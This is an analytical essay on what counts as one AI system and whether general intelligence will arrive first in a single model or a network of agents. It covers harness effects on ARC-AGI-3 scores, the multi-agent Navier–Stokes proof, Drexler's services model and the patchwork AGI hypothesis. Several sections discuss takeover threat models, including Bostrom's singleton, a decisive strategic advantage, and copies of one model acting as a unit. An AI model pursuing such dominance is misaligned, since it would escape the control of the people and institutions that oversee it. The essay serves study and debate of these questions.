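A company could train one model and run a thousand copies of it, 600 in a chatbot app and 400 in a programming tool. That is one AI if you count models, two if you count products, and a thousand if you count running copies.

| What you count | What makes it one | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One set of trained weights, the numbers that make up the network | 1 |
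| Running agents | One task, with its own record of what has happened so far | 1,000 |
| Products | One thing that customers can buy or use | 2 |
| Companies | One owner | 1 |
| Dominant actors | Enough power to overrule everyone else | 0, unless the company becomes that powerful |

The thousand copies have the same abilities and flaws, but they don't have the same aims or information. One may be helping a tenant write a complaint while another helps the landlord answer it, and neither has access to the other's conversation.

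Arguments about the future often confuse these meanings. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the old picture of a "single, titanic mind". They expect intelligence to grow more like a city, with agents that copy themselves, divide up work and recombine the results. But a million such agents could all run the same model and be controlled by one company. If that company could overrule its rivals and governments, it would be a single dominant actor, even without a single mind. Evans and colleagues worry about policies aimed at the titanic mind, "a technology that may never exist". Even if they are right about the mind, policies against concentrated power would still make sense.

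Even "one running agent" is ambiguous, because some chatbots switch between a standard model and a reasoning model mid-conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) defends the view that the individual is one model running on one conversation, so the switch replaces it with another individual. The philosopher David Chalmers prefers to count the whole thread of the conversation as the individual, which survives the switch. Their dispute is about where an AI's mind would be. A user who wants a tax return finished doesn't care which model finishes it, so the thread is usually the more useful unit for testing ability.

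### One model with two scores

*Harness Engineering* (2026) defines an agent as "a model plus a harness". ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, and the results show how much the harness can matter.

With the standard harness, the model gets a plain-text history of the game and of its own visible replies. It reasons privately before each move, but the harness then discards that reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) adds that once the history exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest messages. To keep an idea, the model has to write it in a visible reply and repeat it before the harness deletes that reply. This is rather like a chess game in which an identical twin replaces the player after every move, with only the recent moves and a few notes to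 go on.

The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and when the history gets too long, it condenses the older part instead of deleting it.

ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

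| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
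| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At the same level, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. With the Provider Adapter, effort hardly affects Astra's score, and Astra is cheaper to run at every level. Oddly, with the standard harness, Astra scores higher with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps without private reasoning the model does more of its reasoning in its visible replies, which the harness keeps, but this is a guess.

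The standard score compares Astra with other models when all of them get the same minimal help and must decide for themselves what to write down. The Provider Adapter score measures what Astra can do with the memory its developer designed for it. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage mixed the two, comparing Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. OpenAI also raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by using a different harness that kept its reasoning and summarised old messages.

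Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tried to find out which of the differences between the harnesses matters most. He ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games and changed one main component at a time:

| Old messages | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Yes | No | 9% |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63% |
| Summarised | No | No | 36% |
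| Summarised | No | Yes | 72% |

Most of the improvement was possible without keeping the private reasoning, as long as the model got summaries and was invited to take notes. The exact figures are uncertain because Lencevicius counted only one run per game in each row and chose games on which the harness was known to make a big difference. In one game, two runs with the same standard harness scored 58% and 18%. But even if the 58% run had been counted instead, the average in the first row would have been only 19%.

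A simpler experiment in the same paper helps explain why forgetting does so much damage. A small OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, needed a fact that had dropped out of its history. It succeeded in all 200 trials when it could look the fact up again, but in 15 of 200 when it couldn't, about what guessing would achieve. In an unfamiliar game, the most important facts are often rules that the player has worked out and can't look up.

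### Should a test include the tools?

Burnell and colleagues think testers should assess the whole system, including its built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and outsiders may be unable to separate the parts. A score for the bare model would also be a poor measure of the product people use. The human brain has specialised modules too, so something can have parts and still be one system.

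The drawback is that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness, which they illustrated with a person who is given a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system answers questions about historical events by searching the internet, the test measures its ability to search, not its memory. Giving people the same tools, as Burnell and colleagues propose, makes the comparison fairer, but the test still wouldn't measure memory, since the people would be searching too.

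Hendrycks and colleagues don't accept very long inputs or searchable archives as memory, and they also object to them on practical grounds. A programmer can give a model an entire codebase to read at the start of every session, but this is expensive, and they argue that it fails when a job requires weeks of accumulated experience. Search tools compensate for a model's unreliable recall of facts, but they don't give it memories of its own past work.

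The two positions differ less than they seem to. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a module which keeps adjusting the model's weights could provide real long-term memory, so they don't object to added parts as such. Burnell and colleagues, who judge only results, would also give a lower score to a substitute that failed after a week. A good way to tell a substitute from the real ability is therefore to make the test longer or more varied and see whether the substitute still works.

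The Provider Adapter mainly stops the harness from discarding the model's own thoughts, so by this standard it is not much like a calculator. The people who played the games kept their thoughts too, which makes 99.9% the fairer of the two scores for comparing Astra with people, though it isn't evidence that Astra would remember a game a week later.

Other harnesses add more, such as PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run programs while it played. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no such help. But Astra made these tools itself, which shows more ability than using ready-made ones.

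Nvidia's harness is harder to judge. With it, according to The Next Web, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level. If Nvidia's engineers designed the harness around these games, some of the intelligence was theirs, which is Chollet's objection to systems with built-in answers. A reasonable rule would be to count a component as part of the system only if it existed before its builders knew the tasks.

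### Many voices inside one model

A single model may still contain something that looks like a group. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied the text that reasoning models write before they answer. They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models and four ordinary ones, then used another model to check the text for signs of conversation. Text from DeepSeek-R1, one of the reasoning models, was about 35 percentage points more likely than text from its ordinary counterpart to contain questions that the model then answered, even after adjusting for length. It also switched viewpoints more often. On one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five voices in DeepSeek-R1's text, including a sceptical one that kept rechecking the others' assumptions.

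To test whether the conversation helped, the researchers altered a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 while it worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. A typical puzzle is to make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

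They also trained small models on worked solutions to the same problems, written as either dialogues or monologues, and then rewarded the models for correct answers. One model reached 40% accuracy after starting with dialogues, but only about 18% after starting with monologues.

These experiments are good evidence that arguing with itself helps a model reason, but much weaker evidence that the model contains several reasoners. Kim and colleagues tested the judging model on transcripts of human debates, where it attributed 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. Because every transcript had at least two speakers, the test doesn't show how often the judging model would find several voices in notes one person wrote while thinking through a problem.

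Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. Evans and Agüera y Arcas, who worked on both papers, are bolder in the later one, calling the reasoning "a community conversation". But a novelist can write a convincing quarrel between five characters and still be one person. For most purposes, the voices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning are one system, because they use the same weights, appear in the same text and produce one answer. None of them can hold information that the others lack or continue working after the rest have stopped.

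### Ten thousand agents and one proof

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem involved a group in a much stronger sense. The problem is whether, in the equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed within a finite time. The proof showed that it can.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how agents running an unreleased model found a proof. Staff divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Partway through, staff switched the agents to a further trained version of the model. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to collect the most useful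 ideas from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and verifying it.

Whether one system solved the problem depends on what you count as a system. The work involved one company, at least three models if the two versions of the unreleased one count separately, and thousands of running agents. Customers could not have bought a product that did the same thing. The AGI Society was therefore right that the proof isn't an achievement of Astra alone, although Astra did part of the work. People contributed too. OpenAI's staff chose the problem and redirected the agents, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the solution relied heavily on a method developed by the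 mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

Burnell and colleagues recommend that testers assess whole systems, and they mention systems that call on other AI systems. By that standard, the 10,000 agents could count as one system. But a tester would then have to decide whether the staff who moved agents between problems were part of the system or its environment. If the staff were part of the system, the result would be weaker evidence of what AI can do without people.

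### Weights, memory, goals and control

Several pieces of software could plausibly count as one system for at least four reasons. They may have the same weights, draw on the same memory, pursue the same goal, or be under the same control. In practice, software that meets one of these criteria often fails another.

| Case | Same weights | Shared memory | Same goal | Same control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
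| A thousand copies serving different customers | Yes | No | No | Partly: the company can stop them all, but customers give the instructions |
| A conversation that switches models | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voices in one model's reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Navier–Stokes agents | Mostly | Partly, through messages | Overall, yes | Yes |

Goals are especially hard to compare. The groups trying to prove opposite answers had conflicting tasks, but both tasks served the larger goal of settling the question. Whether the groups had the same goal depends on whether you mean their immediate tasks or that larger goal.

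Arbel and colleagues nevertheless think the law should count AIs by their goals, and they illustrate why with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty carries on. The only way to deter them is then to punish both, as if they were one agent.

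This is a good argument for using goals as the criterion when the question is deterrence, but other questions need other criteria. If researchers find a dangerous flaw in a model, they need to fix every copy with those weights, including the ones working for the tenant and the landlord. Someone who wants to know whether an assistant has seen a confidential file needs to know which agents share its memory. A test of general intelligence should count everything that works together on the tasks as one system, even if the parts have different weights.

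Goals are also hard to observe from outside. Arbel and colleagues accept this and propose a new kind of company, owned by people but run by AIs, that could hold money and computing power. The AIs running a company would risk losing those resources if they shared control with AIs with different goals, so they would have a reason to sort themselves into groups with common goals. Nobody has tried this, and it would work only if AIs were good at judging one another's goals.

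### When a group becomes an agent

Philosophers faced a similar problem long before AI agents existed, because people say that a company wants to expand or a court has reached a decision. Christian List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that organised groups such as corporations, courts and states can be agents with goals of their own, "over and above their individual members".

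A puzzle that List and Philip Pettit analysed mathematically in 2002 shows why a group's opinion can't always be just the majority opinion of its members. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) illustrates it with a court of three judges. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Suppose the judges vote like this:

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
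|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority holds that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it, yet denies that the defendant is liable. The court can avoid this contradiction by voting only on the first two questions and working out liability from the answers. It will then find the defendant liable, even though two of its three judges disagree. That verdict belongs to the court as a whole, and it exists only because the court has a procedure for keeping its decisions consistent.

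The same thing could happen to a network of AI agents that votes on each step of an argument. Each agent could reason well while the network contradicted itself, even if the agents had identical weights but had seen different evidence. To count as one reasoner, the network would need an equivalent of the court's procedure, such as a coordinating agent or a shared record that every new conclusion must be consistent with.

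The Navier–Stokes agents had this only to a limited extent. Lean ensured that the final proof was consistent, but it didn't check the agents' other beliefs, and OpenAI's staff decided what to work on next. A corporation still owes its debts after all its employees have been replaced. The 10,000 agents were organised well enough to solve one problem, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the group could make its own commitments and keep them after the project ended.

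## Will general intelligence appear first in one system or in a network of systems?

For a long time, people who wrote about advanced AI mostly imagined one machine that surpassed everything else. In the main alternative, which the engineer K. Eric Drexler set out in 2019, general ability comes from a large collection of limited programs, much as a city can supply almost anything although no single shop does. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since developed a similar idea into the hypothesis that a network may reach AGI before any of its members does.

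### Bostrom's single dominant agent

Much of the vocabulary for the older picture comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and controls major matters such as taxation. Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, because human societies have kept combining into larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international alliances. One benefit would be an end to arms races. Bostrom's sources on the danger of arms races include Mark Gubrud's paper on nanotechnology.

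In Bostrom's usage, "singleton" describes who has the final say, regardless of how many machines are involved. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world republic, and a singleton can contain many independent agents with goals of their own. The Cosmos Institute's *Faster Horses* notes that people sometimes also use the term for an isolated AI system that can do most cognitive tasks, even though such a system might have no power over anyone.

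In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom explained how one AI project might come to dominate. According to Katja Grace's summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the project would need a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough for complete world domination, and it is more likely to get one if AI improves quickly. A project six months ahead of another would be about 1.4 times as capable if AI doubles in ability every year, but 64 times as capable if AI doubles in ability every month.

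Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the same post. He argued that new technologies usually spread because their owners gain most by selling them widely, and small groups then fall behind large ones. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then it would only match a $10 trillion budget, which Christiano noted is a modest fraction of world output.

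Bostrom and Christiano disagreed about power, which is a separate matter from where general intelligence first appears. One project could build AGI as a single model and still have rivals a few months behind.

### Drexler's alternative: many limited services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed Comprehensive AI Services in place of a dominant machine. In a summary with the same title, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) defines a service as an AI system that delivers limited results for some task, using limited resources and time. A program that translates a page and then stops is a service, even if it translates better than any human and knows a great deal of history and engineering.

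People will always come up with tasks that no program in such a collection covers, but Drexler argues that the collection can grow to cover them, because building a new service is also a task. AI researchers take a problem, decide what kinds of solution to search through, write down an objective, and run an optimisation method until they have a working program. As AI improves, services can take over each of these steps.

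In Drexler's view, a collection of AI services that can keep developing new abilities is generally intelligent, even if none of its parts is. Suppose an olive grower wants a program that spots diseased leaves. One service collects and labels photographs, another designs a network, and others train and test it. Within a day, the collection has gained a new ability. The same process could accelerate AI research without any program rewriting itself, because better components produce better services, which help to build better components.

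Drexler concluded that general-purpose agents would offer "no compelling value" beyond this. In *Book Review* (Alexander, 2019), the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the idea with older machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but engineers could build the car, the crane and the gun separately.

Drexler rejected two separate assumptions, that advanced AI would be one system and that it would pursue open-ended goals. Either can be true without the other. A model that answers any question and then stops is a single system without an open-ended goal, while a network of programs told to maximise a company's share price has an open-ended goal but is made up of many systems.

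### Objections to the services model

Shah agreed that services would come first, because engineers can usually build structured systems sooner and with less computing power. But he expected that a single general agent, once someone could build one, would outperform the services at most tasks. He based this on the success of end-to-end training, in which one network learns every step from raw input to final answer. Engineers used to divide image recognition into stages they designed themselves, such as finding edges, then shapes, then objects. Networks that learned all the stages together did better, and the same happened with language.

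Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubts that difficult work divides neatly. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019), he gives the example of writing that critique. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise that impression as he wrote, and draw on broad background knowledge. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Ngo accepts that a general intelligence may have parts, as the brain does, but he objects to parts whose jobs people have to specify in advance, because people don't know the best way to divide up thinking.

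Ngo also argues that people use largely the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If a legal service and a medical service both need to reason about causes, read carefully and guess what a client wants, it is probably more efficient to build those abilities once. A system that already has them can also learn a new job quickly, whereas a new service needs its own training.

In Drexler's scheme, the service that builds other services is the hardest to keep limited. To produce a leaf checker, it has to work out what the olive grower needs, what counts as a mistake and where to find examples. To do this for any request, it needs a broad understanding of the world, which is much of what people mean by general intelligence. Ngo raises this problem about any overseer that combines services for unfamiliar tasks. He guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of limited services too.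 The central disagreement is whether that would work as well as one general system.

Alexander has similar doubts. People planning a defence against nuclear attack have few past examples to learn from, so they rely on common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. Drexler agrees that such work requires broad knowledge and the ability to learn on the spot, but still calls it a service. Alexander also suspects that agents may be easier to train than services, and that choosing what to read or whom to ask may be inseparable from thinking well. If agents work better, he expects pressure to build them.

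Language models then settled part of the argument. After the release of GPT-4, Drexler said that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but that a single technology could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He conceded that this seriously weakened his claim that a general agent would be more complicated than a set of services, though he didn't think it refuted the claim. He also concluded that generality makes specialisation easier, because a general model is easy to adapt to a particular job. On this revised view there are still many services, but many of them may be the same model in different roles.

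### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, cite Drexler's model as a precedent for their own hypothesis. They define AGI as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans routinely perform, and argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. No single AI system has every skill that people have.
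2. Specialised agents are cheaper for most tasks, so people will build many different ones.
3. Shared protocols let agents find one another and pass on work.
4. A group of agents can therefore cover the full range of human skills before any one agent does.

To support the first step, Tomašev and colleagues point to models that reason at doctoral level but make embarrassing mistakes on easy tasks. The second step is economic, since most businesses don't need the best model for most jobs and choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Harnesses add to the variety, because software that makes an agent better at legal research may make it worse at everything else.

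The protocols in the third step are technical standards for communication. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects models to outside tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent lets agents made by different companies exchange tasks. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards could matter as much as improvements in the agents. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains difficult, but it could grow very quickly if connecting them becomes almost effortless. A better method of assigning tasks could then suddenly turn the network into an AGI.

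In their example, a group of agents produces a financial analysis that no member can produce alone. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A combines everything into a summary.

The example proves less than it seems to, because the four agents differ mainly in their tools. An engineer could give one capable agent a search engine, a document reader and a place to run code, and the group would then have no ability that this agent lacked. The hypothesis is interesting only if the members lack something that an engineer can't simply give to one of them.

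In one sense the network can't lose the race. A group that includes the most capable system can at least match it by giving it all the work. The real issue is whether there will be a period when the group is generally intelligent and none of its members is, and whether it will last long enough to matter. That depends on which abilities the members lack:

| | Reads medical scans | Writes software | Negotiates prices | Still knows next month what it learned today |
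|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agent 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | No | Yes | No |
| **All three together** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

AI systems working together can make up for a weakness only if some of them don't share it. This is a serious problem for the hypothesis that general intelligence will appear first in a network, because current systems all seem to lack long-term memory. A group can keep shared records, as an office does, but these wouldn't qualify as memory under some definitions of AGI.

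People also disagree about whether a patchwork of specialized systems would count as general intelligence. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that an "archipelago of experts" would, even without a unifying principle, because human intelligence also consists mostly of brittle expertise in particular fields. Marcus and Brundage took the opposite view in their bet, where ten separate programs don't count. An archipelago could do every existing job and still fail at a new one. To handle new jobs, it would need something like Drexler's service for building services, which might already be general.

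### Did past leaps in intelligence come from groups?

Evans and colleagues give a historical reason to expect a network. In their account, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with group size. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then created institutions that could plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy, and Evans and colleagues regard the accounting system as more intelligent in practice than the scribe.

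The scribe is a good example of what a patchwork could do, but the primates support a different conclusion. According to the hypothesis that Evans and colleagues cite, the demands of social life led animals in larger groups to evolve greater intelligence, with the improvement occurring in each animal's own brain.

People also had to organise in groups to use more brainpower, because nobody can enlarge a brain tenfold, copy what it knows into another brain or merge two brains. Engineers, however, can enlarge a model and copy it exactly. Language models have also absorbed much of what human groups learned. Evans and colleagues fairly describe such a model as the accumulated product of human social life, but this means that one system can now hold knowledge that once required a civilisation to store.

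Ngo draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. He expects AGI to resemble the only general intelligence we know, which is a species made up of individuals who pursue open-ended goals. Neither argument is strong, because both generalise from one species with limitations that machines don't share.

### The case for a single system

The best reason to expect a single system is that skills learned in one large training run can support one another. A model that learns to program may get better at step-by-step reasoning, which it can then use for tax law. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that with more computing power and training tasks, AI systems improve predictably at nearly every mental skill his colleagues can measure. His company sells such models, but the record since 2019 mostly supports him. Still, broad improvement doesn't guarantee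 that every skill becomes good enough, since GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories.

*Position* (2026) argues that systems of cooperating agents are a more promising path to AGI than enlarging one model, and correctly notes that no single model leads on every benchmark. But to be an AGI, a system only needs to reach the required level in every area, just as a student can pass every subject without coming top in any. *Position* also admits that nobody has proved that agent systems are better overall.

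Low prices are a good reason to expect many specialised agents, but a poor one to expect that a group of them will become general before any single system does. Suppose a general model costs $1 per task and specialists cost 10 cents. If specialists can handle 90 out of 100 tasks, using them reduces the bill from $100 to $19. But the general model still does the ten difficult tasks. It could already do all 100, and the network only makes them cheaper. If no system can do those ten tasks, the specialists' low price doesn't enable the group to do them.

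Cost does matter under a definition that includes it, such as the one used by the forecasting panel LEAP. A general model might have every ability LEAP requires but exceed the cost limit, while a network that used the model sparingly stayed within it. The network would then be the first AGI by LEAP's definition, but only because it was cheaper.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers other reasons for using several agents. Agents can work on separate parts of a task at the same time, and one can check another's results. It also argues that a team of specialised models can beat a generalist, just as a team of human specialists does. However, human specialists exist largely because nobody has time to master both surgery and bridge design. A model that has already learned both needs only a short instruction to take on either role.

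Coordination takes effort too. Four agents form 6 pairs, and 100 agents form 4,950. Tomašev and colleagues reply that one coordinating agent can communicate with every other agent directly and very quickly, so a network needs fewer layers of management than a human organisation. With 100 agents, that would reduce the number of links to 99. But the coordinator would have to understand the other 99 agents' work well enough to divide up the task and notice errors, which again requires breadth. Each message also leaves out some of what the sender knows, and a protocol that ensures delivery can't ensure that the message includes what the recipient needs.

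Standard protocols can even help a single system. If one agent can connect to every database and program in a company, the company has less need for a separate agent for each.

The Cosmos Institute, which favours the network view, describes how a team of agents might launch a new software feature. One drafts the design while another attacks it to find security flaws and a third checks data laws in different regions. A single AI worker would do these jobs one after another. But the institute acknowledges that permissions, accountability and budgets make it easier for a company to add an AI worker than to reorganise around a network. A customer might therefore deal with what looks like one worker, even if it contains several agents.

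Large single models also have an advantage in computing power, because a loose network of small developers would struggle to match the number of chips that OpenAI used to train Astra. *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* (2025) responds that even a leading laboratory depends on investors, chip makers, data centre owners and customers. The laboratory needs other firms to adapt its most powerful models to particular businesses in order to sell them well, and every chip that serves customers is unavailable for research. The post cites Microsoft's support for Sam Altman during OpenAI's boardroom dispute as evidence of how much influence such partners have.

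This is a reasonable objection to scenarios in which one company escapes all outside control, but it has little bearing on whether AGI will be one system or many. An airliner depends on thousands of suppliers and is still one aircraft. Similarly, a model could be generally intelligent by itself even if its developer needed a hundred partners to pay for it.

### Which limits of 2025 still hold?

Tomašev and colleagues based much of the patchwork hypothesis on what single agents couldn't do at the time. They noted that most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. They also expected a group of agents to get around limited context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and limited access to tools.

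Several of these limits have eased. In January 2026, Amodei cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. Later models can handle longer tasks, and Astra can usually find the right item in a very long text.

This progress doesn't refute the hypothesis, because better members also make better groups. But fast progress shortens the period in which only a group qualifies. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, for example, has risen by about 3 points a month. If a team of agents scored 9 points above the best single agent, a single agent would reach the team's score in three months at that rate, compared with three years at 3 points a year.

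The economic premise has held up better. Large models still cost more to run than small ones, so companies still have good reason to use cheap models for routine work. The lack of long-term memory hasn't clearly changed either. It may therefore be the best remaining argument for a group of systems, if the group can turn shared records into something as useful as learning from experience.

### Many copies of one model

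Amodei describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of many copies of one general AI system. The system, which he calls "powerful AI", is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and works by itself for days or weeks. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work separately or together, and some groups may have extra training for particular tasks.

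A million copies working at ten times human speed could do as much thinking in a day as ten million people, but they wouldn't know ten million times as much, because identical copies start with the same knowledge. Fortune (2026) describes Amodei's imaginary country as having the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, but real laureates would have studied different things.

Copies of one model can share the same flaws, which affects how well they can check one another. Suppose each copy gets a certain kind of question wrong 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of three copies would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three made the same mistakes because of a shared flaw in their training, the vote would still be wrong 10% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in copies, since agents built on one model are less likely to have conflicting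 aims. But their similarity also makes them worse at catching one another's mistakes.

By most definitions, Amodei's scenario fits the single-system view. Each copy already has the full range of mental abilities, so general intelligence appears in one system and is then copied. But Amodei also allows that powerful AI "might involve several interacting models". *AGIs as collectives* suggests that developers who train agents together may face a trade-off between making each one more intelligent and running more of them.

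Having many copies of a model doesn't automatically give anyone Bostrom's decisive advantage. Grace points out that the copies could together be far more capable than humanity and still not act as a unit, because different people control them. A company that recalled all its copies and set them to work on one goal would be much closer to that advantage than a company that rented them out.

Copies can also form a patchwork if each falls short of general intelligence. Suppose the owner of the office system that forgets everything overnight runs a hundred copies and has them maintain a common handbook. One copy writes down a new procedure, another corrects it after a customer complains, and every copy reads the relevant page before starting a job. The group keeps what it has learned, although each copy still forgets it. An engineer could describe this as a network of a hundred agents that share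 a memory, or as one model with a good harness that runs in a hundred places. Both descriptions are accurate, so in this case the question of whether the network or the single system came first has no useful answer.

The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem mostly shared one model and one owner, so they resembled Amodei's "country of geniuses" more than a market of specialists. One mathematics project can't show how general intelligence will arrive, but together with the success of general-purpose models since 2019, it suggests that many copies of one capable model are more likely than a patchwork of very different specialists.

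### Observations that would separate the views

A fairly simple experiment could distinguish the three possibilities. Researchers would give the same broad set of tasks to the strongest model alone, a group of its copies, and a group that combines it with specialist models from other developers. All three would have the same tools and the same limit on computation.

| Result | View it supports |
|---|---|
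| The model alone does as well as either group | One system |
| The group of copies does better than the model alone, and adding specialists makes no further difference | Many copies |
| The mixed group does better than the other two | Patchwork |

To support the patchwork hypothesis, the mixed group would also have to pass a threshold for general intelligence that the strongest model failed, across many fields. A better score in finance alone would only show that the group was good at finance. It would also matter whether the advantage lasted after the next model was released. If each new model could do alone what had required a team six months earlier, a team's performance would only show what single systems could soon do.

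Drexler's original model, by contrast, predicts that companies will handle unfamiliar tasks by having AI build dedicated programs, and that these programs will work better than a general model given the right instructions. If he was wrong, fewer and fewer tasks will need a dedicated program.

Long-term memory may provide the clearest evidence on this question, because all current models seem to lack it. If a developer finds a way for one model to keep learning after its release, networks will have had no head start on the most important missing ability. Alternatively, networks might begin to manage projects that last for months, learning from their mistakes through shared records, while each agent in them still remembers nothing from previous days.

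## Do many AI agents working together outperform one?

Teams of AI agents can do much better than a single agent on tasks that divide into separate parts, and much worse when each step depends on the one before. In most comparisons so far, the team's average advantage disappears when the single agent can use as much computation as the team. These results matter for the patchwork hypothesis that a group of agents may reach AGI before any of its members does.

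### What a group has to beat

*Superminds Test* (Li, Li et al., 2026) defines collective intelligence as a group doing better than its best member would have done alone, without a hierarchy or procedure set in advance. If the members of a quiz team would score 60, 70 and 90 alone, a team score of 80 beats their average but doesn't count. In most experiments, the designers assign the team's roles, so only the requirement to beat the best member applies.

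The definition doesn't mention computation, and a group nearly always uses more of it. Five agents that discuss a question for two rounds make about ten times as many calls to a model as one agent that answers once. If the group does better, the reason may be the discussion, or it may be the extra computation, which one agent could have used just as well. An equal-budget comparison separates these explanations by giving the group and the single agent the same amount of computation.

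*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) averages the results of an experiment by Choi, Zhu and Li over 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single run was right 67.0% of the time, five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time, and a majority vote on the answers those five agents gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time. Debate took more computation than the vote and did worse on average. But one combination accounts for about half of the gap between them, and debate was behind in only 7 of the 14, so the safer conclusion is that debating didn't help.

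### Why extra agents can help or hurt

Suppose a job has five steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time. All five succeed only 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time. The rate is the same whether one agent does all the steps or five agents do one each, but the five also have to hand over their work. If each of the four handovers loses something essential 2% of the time, the success rate falls to 71%. But a checker who caught and fixed half of the errors at every step would raise the original 77% to 88%.

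With voting, the benefit depends instead on whether the agents make different mistakes, as it does with copies of one model. If three agents are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% when they always err together. If their errors coincide on half of the questions and are independent on the other half, the vote is right about 85% of the time. Even the full gain to 90% doesn't show that a team is better, because one agent might also reach 90% by thinking three times as long.

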